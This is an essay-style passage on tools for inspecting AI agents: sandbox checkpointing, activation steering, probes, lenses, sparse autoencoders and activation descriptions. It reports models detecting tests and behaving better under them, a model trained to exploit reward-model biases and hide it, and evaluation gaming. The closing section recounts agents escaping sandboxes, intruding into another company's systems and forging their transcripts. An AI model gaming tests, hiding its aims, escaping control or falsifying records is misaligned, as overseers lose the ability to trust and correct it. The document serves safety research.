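| E2B virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | yes |
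| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | yes |

DeltaBox is fast because little changes between steps. In the team's programming tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the programs' memory and about 0.005% of the files. To save, DeltaBox makes the current files read-only and writes later changes to a new layer on top. It also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares memory with the running one until either changes. Saving happens while the agent waits for the model's next response, so it adds no delay. To restore, DeltaBox switches back to the old layers and resumes a copy of the frozen process.

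These are the developers' own measurements, and most evaluators don't need such speed. Saving an E2B machine after each of 200 commands would add about three and a half minutes to a run that takes 15 minutes to generate. The extra speed matters more for an evaluator who wants to explore thousands of branches.

Restoring a snapshot of the sandbox cannot undo what the agent did outside it, such as sending an email or changing a remote database. Dong and colleagues write that undoing such changes needs help from the remote service, for example a transaction that it can cancel. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that keeps its record of external effects when it restores a checkpoint, so the log still shows what happened. The system also checks permissions again when it creates a branch, so the branch cannot use a permission that has since been withdrawn.

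Evaluators can avoid most irreversible actions by replacing outside services with simulated ones. They can also record every tool's replies and return them during the second run, much as an emulator replays the traffic from its testbench. This works only as long as the model issues the same commands. If the model deleted a file in the first run but reads it in the second, the log contains no reply for the new command, and the evaluator needs a restored sandbox in which to run it.

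If the evaluator restores a sandbox after a day, its clock may show a day's gap between two commands, and live connections will have timed out. When several agents work together, the evaluator has to stop them all at a consistent point or replay the others' messages.

### Whether the model notices

Reading an activation doesn't change the model's input, though a hook can change the rounding. Pausing the run doesn't change the input either, unless a timestamp reveals the pause. Changing an activation, however, can put the model in a state that no text would produce.

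*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost never exactly matches the activation from any prompt. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many of the possible activation vectors, and steering almost certainly produces one outside that set. This result is weak on its own, because even a tiny push would have the same effect, and the proof assumes exact numbers, whereas real models round. The size of the push matters more, and Shih and colleagues' vectors were large, at 26 and 77 times the natural change. Mishra and colleagues are still right to conclude that if a model misbehaves only when steered, this does not show that a user could get the same behavior with a prompt.

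Strong steering also makes the text worse. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence fell sooner and more steeply when steering exaggerated a personality trait than when it suppressed one, and that standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the decline. Steering along a curved path through the activations may help. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days lie on a ring, a straight line from one day to another crosses the middle, where no day lies. Steering along the curve gave outputs more like the model's normal ones than steering along the straight line did.

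Models can sometimes report such changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, then added a vector for a word such as "dust" and asked whether they detected anything. Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the word about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never reported one. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected one.

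These rates may understate what models can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose answers normally denied any injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs of having detected one. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%.

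Researchers disagree about what the reports mean. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey had found no such effect in a similar check on Opus 4.1. Zou and colleagues avoided the problem by asking models which of ten tokens had received the injection. Gemma 3 12B was right 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, though the team had selected concepts that the models located well. Patching also showed where Llama 3.1 8B gets its answer. Replacing the output of a single head in layer 17 with its value from a run without an injection reduced accuracy the most, while patching most other heads made almost no difference.

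Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may detect only that something is odd. They used an unusual prompt instead of an injection to push four open models towards a concept, and the models often still reported an injection. This is a good argument against calling the ability introspection, but it doesn't remove the problem for evaluators, because a model that detects something odd might behave differently whether or not it can identify the cause.

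Training can make detection far more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained a Qwen model to report injections, and its detection rate on new concepts rose from 7.9% to 95.5% with no false alarms. But steering the trained models towards wrong answers succeeded more often than before training, by 4 to 25 percentage points, partly because the untrained models tended to produce garbled text under strong steering instead of the wrong answer.

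A model may still detect a change when researchers edit the transcript instead of the activations. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own.

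## What internal values can tell an evaluator

Before patching or steering a model, an evaluator needs some idea of what its values mean to decide which one to change. A chip designer knows what the values in a chip mean from its design, but a language model comes with no such description, so an evaluator can read every value at a given step and still not find the fault.

### The missing specification

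Every signal in a chip design has a name in the source code, and a specification sets out how the design should behave. Wei and colleagues traced their accelerator's hang to a handshake, and they could recognize the fault because a handshake has rules. Engineers can also write these rules as assertions.

Suppose the evaluator reads entry 3,117 of the residual stream after layer 50 and finds 0.82. No source code names that entry, and nobody decided what it should mean or what its correct value would be, because training adjusted the weights until the model's output scored well. The evaluator therefore can't write an assertion to check the value. The evaluator's one rule, that the model should keep the file, is about behavior, and the transcript already shows that the model broke it. The transcript doesn't show whether the model had lost track of the instruction or thought the whole task was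 a test.

Concepts don't line up neatly with entries either. A model can represent more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many entries. Three concepts can share two entries like this:

| Concept | Direction |
| --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) |

An evaluator who sees only the first entry, 0.5, can't tell whether A is present at half strength, which gives (0.5, 0), or A and B are both present at full strength, which gives (0.5, 0.87). The second entry distinguishes the two cases, but only for someone who already knows the three directions, and finding them takes most of the effort in a real model.

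This problem may be smaller than researchers used to think, at least inside the MLPs. Each entry in an MLP's inner vector, called a neuron, adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. The neurons selected in the paper generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. But even a reliable label doesn't tell an evaluator when a neuron should be active. For example, an evaluator may know that a neuron responds to file deletion without knowing whether it should have been active at step 40,000.

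### Activation probes

An evaluator uses an activation probe to answer one question chosen in advance. To build the probe, the evaluator collects prompts already labeled, for example, as tests or ordinary requests, and finds a direction that separates their activations. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes scoring a new prompt by computing the dot product of the probe's direction with each token's residual stream vector at one layer, then averaging the results. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and two tokens have activations (2, 1) and (0, 1), their scores are 2.0 and 0.8, and the prompt's score is 1.4.

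The study measures success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The evaluator can calculate AUROC for every layer to see where the model carries the information most clearly.

Averaging scores across tokens suits short prompts better than long runs. If 20 tokens out of 40,000 scored 10 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.005, too small to notice. Using the highest score instead would catch those 20 tokens, but a single stray value could then raise a false alarm.

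A probe can also learn the wrong property. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* repeats a warning from the researcher Devbunova that prompt format can confound this kind of evidence. If most of the labeled tests are multiple-choice questions, the probe may only detect that format. It would still score close to 1.0 on similar data, so the evaluator has to try it on tests written in a different style.

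An evaluator who has saved the tokens can train a probe long after the run and apply it to a replay. But someone first has to think of a property to probe for and find labeled examples of it.

### Lenses

A lens doesn't need labels. The simplest version, the logit lens, converts the residual stream partway through the model directly into vocabulary scores, skipping the remaining layers. Just before the model issues the delete command, the evaluator might find "delete" among the highest-scoring tokens by layer 40.

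The direct conversion often predicts the model's final choice poorly, so researchers train a correction for each place they want to read:

scores = W · norm(Lh + b)

Here h is the activation, W is the model's vocabulary matrix, and norm is the model's final rescaling. Training adjusts the matrix L and the vector b until the lens's probabilities are close to the model's final probabilities.

Each correction L is large, with 67 million numbers for a model with a width of 8,192. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, replace most of L with the product of two thin matrices, which cuts the count to about a million at their default setting. This allowed them to fit 482 lenses to Llama 3.3 70B, six per layer plus two more, covering attention and the MLPs as well as the residual stream.

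Using lenses in many places, the team found that a behavior may be most visible in one part of the model while changing a value has the most effect in another. An evaluator who finds "delete" at layer 40 therefore can't assume that patching layer 40 would prevent the deletion.

Another problem is that a trained lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can skip past what the layer currently represents. It might list "delete" as soon as the context makes a deletion likely, before the model has computed anything about deleting. Anthropic's Jacobian lens avoids this by measuring how small changes to an activation would affect the output, averaged over many positions. Some positions give very noisy results that distort the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. Their version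 more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but the output is still a list of tokens, and no single token expresses an idea such as "the user won't check this".

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find a model's directions automatically. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

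f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training keeps x̂ close to x while penalizing the use of many features at once. Given the activation (0.5, 0.87) from the earlier example, a good SAE would output A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0.

The features come without names, and there can be millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, presents software that uses language models to describe each feature and score how good each description is.

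OpenAI's alignment blog describes how to narrow the list of features for a particular fault. Researchers collected 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They estimated how much every feature contributed to each answer and kept the 100 whose contributions differed most between the two kinds. Many of these features pointed towards words such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "hacker". The comparison partly makes up for the missing specification, because the acceptable answers show what the values look like when the model answers acceptably.

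An SAE can only show concepts it learned from its own training text, so an evaluator can read every feature and still miss a concept. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers, auditing agents could uncover a model's hidden objective with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but not with one trained on text that left those documents out. Choosing the training text is therefore a little like choosing hardware probes before the run.

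### Describing activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, which it receives in place of a word in its prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested the method on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method.

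Developers train oracles on examples with known answers, which cover a narrow range of subjects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It uses two copies of the model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important scores badly.

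The team's autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved, so the team now starts by training both copies on ordinary summaries.

The descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and a claim that appeared at several neighboring tokens was more likely to be true. The team could check these claims against the text, but it couldn't do the same for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an evaluator cares about.

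An independent method can sometimes confirm such a claim. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its activation descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that number afterwards. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the team concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis traced the influence of SAE features on the answer and also found that the model had calculated 491 in advance and given it more weight than the tool's result.

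Oracles make this kind of error too, and theirs can be harder to spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted an oracle's scores by up to 10%, and that an oracle can use what the question says to invent a plausible answer. If the evaluator asks whether the model knew the file was important, a "yes" may reflect the question more than the activation.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

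Evaluators have used internal values most often to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting written remarks such as "this looks like a test" gives only a lower bound on evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

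Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each, and marked the transcript as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. As a control, they used 50 real programming sessions from inside Anthropic, and the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

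As expected, rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Still, the percentages aren't estimates of how strongly the model suspects a test. A sample of 50 tokens can also miss short passages. If the relevant passage takes up 40 tokens out of 4,000, the sample misses it about 60% of the time. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in writing. Sampling more tokens would help only partly, because even tokens right next to the written remarks showed no sign of this awareness.

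To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changed the result, and not just whether it was present, researchers steer the model away from the idea of a test and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, describes how Anthropic picked features that had become more prominent during alignment training and steered against some of them. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this work was one of the cases that influenced his team's change of direction.

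Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the result from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found signs that GLM-5, an open model with about 750 billion parameters, was gaming evaluations, and that the larger Kimi K2.5 was aware of them. They did not find the same in smaller models. Smith writes in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, that the institute then tried Anthropic's steering method on GLM-5. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a related experiment on a much smaller model. Each experiment also included steering with control vectors unrelated to testing.

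| Model | Effect of test-related steering | Effect of control vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | moderately more misbehavior with one vector | much smaller (random vectors) |
| GLM-5 | changed how often it chose blackmail | about as large (vectors from unrelated pairs of prompts) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | changed results on three tasks | none of the same effects (random vectors) |

The institute used stricter controls than random vectors, which mostly point in directions the model doesn't use and so tend to have little effect. Its control vectors came from real pairs of prompts, such as two sentences that differ in where somebody puts a book, so they point in directions that carry meaning in the model. If such a vector changes the blackmail rate as much as a test-related one does, the change may come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its suspicion that it is being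 tested. Controls of this kind would make the Opus 4.6 result more convincing.

Steering has worked well where researchers already knew how the model behaved in deployment. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made it behave in tests as it did in deployment, even though the team had built the steering vector from the model before this training. But a habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to remove than one that developed by itself.

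Methods that alter a model's internal values matter most when the model suspects a test in nearly every run, because the evaluator then has too few runs without that suspicion to compare with the rest. The remaining options are to make the tests more realistic or to alter the internal values that represent the suspicion.

### Auditing a model with a hidden trait

Researchers also test these tools by training a model to have a hidden trait and asking an auditor to find it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this with 33 models finetuned in narrow ways, for example to treat false claims about baking as true or to give risky financial advice.

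The method compares each altered model with its original. Both process the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text, and a program averages the difference between their activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. It then converts the average differences into words and uses them to steer the altered model. One model had developed a preference for cats from training on only number sequences. Its differences converted into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team steered the model with them and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a "cozy cat coffee".

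An AI agent with these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But the traces were so clear partly because all the training examples shared a subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect, so the advantage would probably be much smaller on a model with broader training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly notes that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviors would also find faults that arise naturally.

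Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about a fictional research paper. The paper described biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known errors.

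Agents with activation descriptions could find the reason behind the model's odd behaviors without seeing any of the training data. In one typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got chocolate in it, and saw the chocolate described as a known reward-model bias. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the bias as a general idea. The descriptions didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviors. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did just as well without looking inside the model.

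### Whether more visibility would help

One argument for full-state inspection is that unforeseen faults involve values nobody thought to record. During its training, Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The model was apparently treating Russian as the user's real language, which nobody would have built a probe to detect in advance. This finding led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

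The choice of layer mattered too. In the reward-model audit, descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't, although they often mentioned individual biases. An evaluator who had saved only the later layer would have missed the explanation.

The opposing argument is that interpretation is the bottleneck. A description can run to nearly 500 tokens, so describing one layer at every step of a 40,000-token run could produce up to 20 million tokens of text. Describing all 80 layers of a large model could produce up to 1.6 billion tokens and would require an autoencoder for each layer. Nobody could read that much, so another model would have to search the descriptions, whose claims are often wrong in detail.

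The companies with the most access have moved towards this second view. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim to fully understand a model's mechanisms and now favors work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team had found a complete account difficult to produce but was making progress on translating activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

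The same update gives reasons for wanting more visibility. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their reasoning, evaluators can learn less from transcripts about why the models act as they do. Lindsey adds that investigating an incident often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

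For now, interpretation seems to be the tighter limit. Someone who recorded every activation today could interpret only a small part of them. But the tools are improving on a scale of months, and evaluators can apply new ones to saved runs. For example, an evaluator who kept the tokens and weights from a run in early 2026 could now apply activation descriptions that didn't exist at the time.

### Who can look inside

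Anyone with enough GPUs can inspect an open model. The UK AI Security Institute could look inside GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 because their developers had published the weights. Many of the Chinese models that outside testers now worry about also have published weights. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that Kimi K2.6 recognized a test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Other researchers can use internal values to investigate why the models do this.

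The developer of a closed model usually analyzes its internals itself. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and outsiders can't repeat those analyses. Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 before its release and decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals. This is unconfirmed, but steering against evaluation awareness was an obvious next experiment, and Anthropic ran it rather than Apollo.

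An outside evaluator without access to internals can still ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its evaluation scenarios from real use when prompted to. In the same work, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behavior. Asking a model directly can't settle this, because the question may lead it to a conclusion it hadn't reached during the test, and it might answer dishonestly.

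Outside investigators have had to work without access to the models' internal values even after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. The agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

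Checking the token probabilities in a replay might have exposed some forgeries, but METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators can do little with a right to inspect internal values if nobody can run the model.
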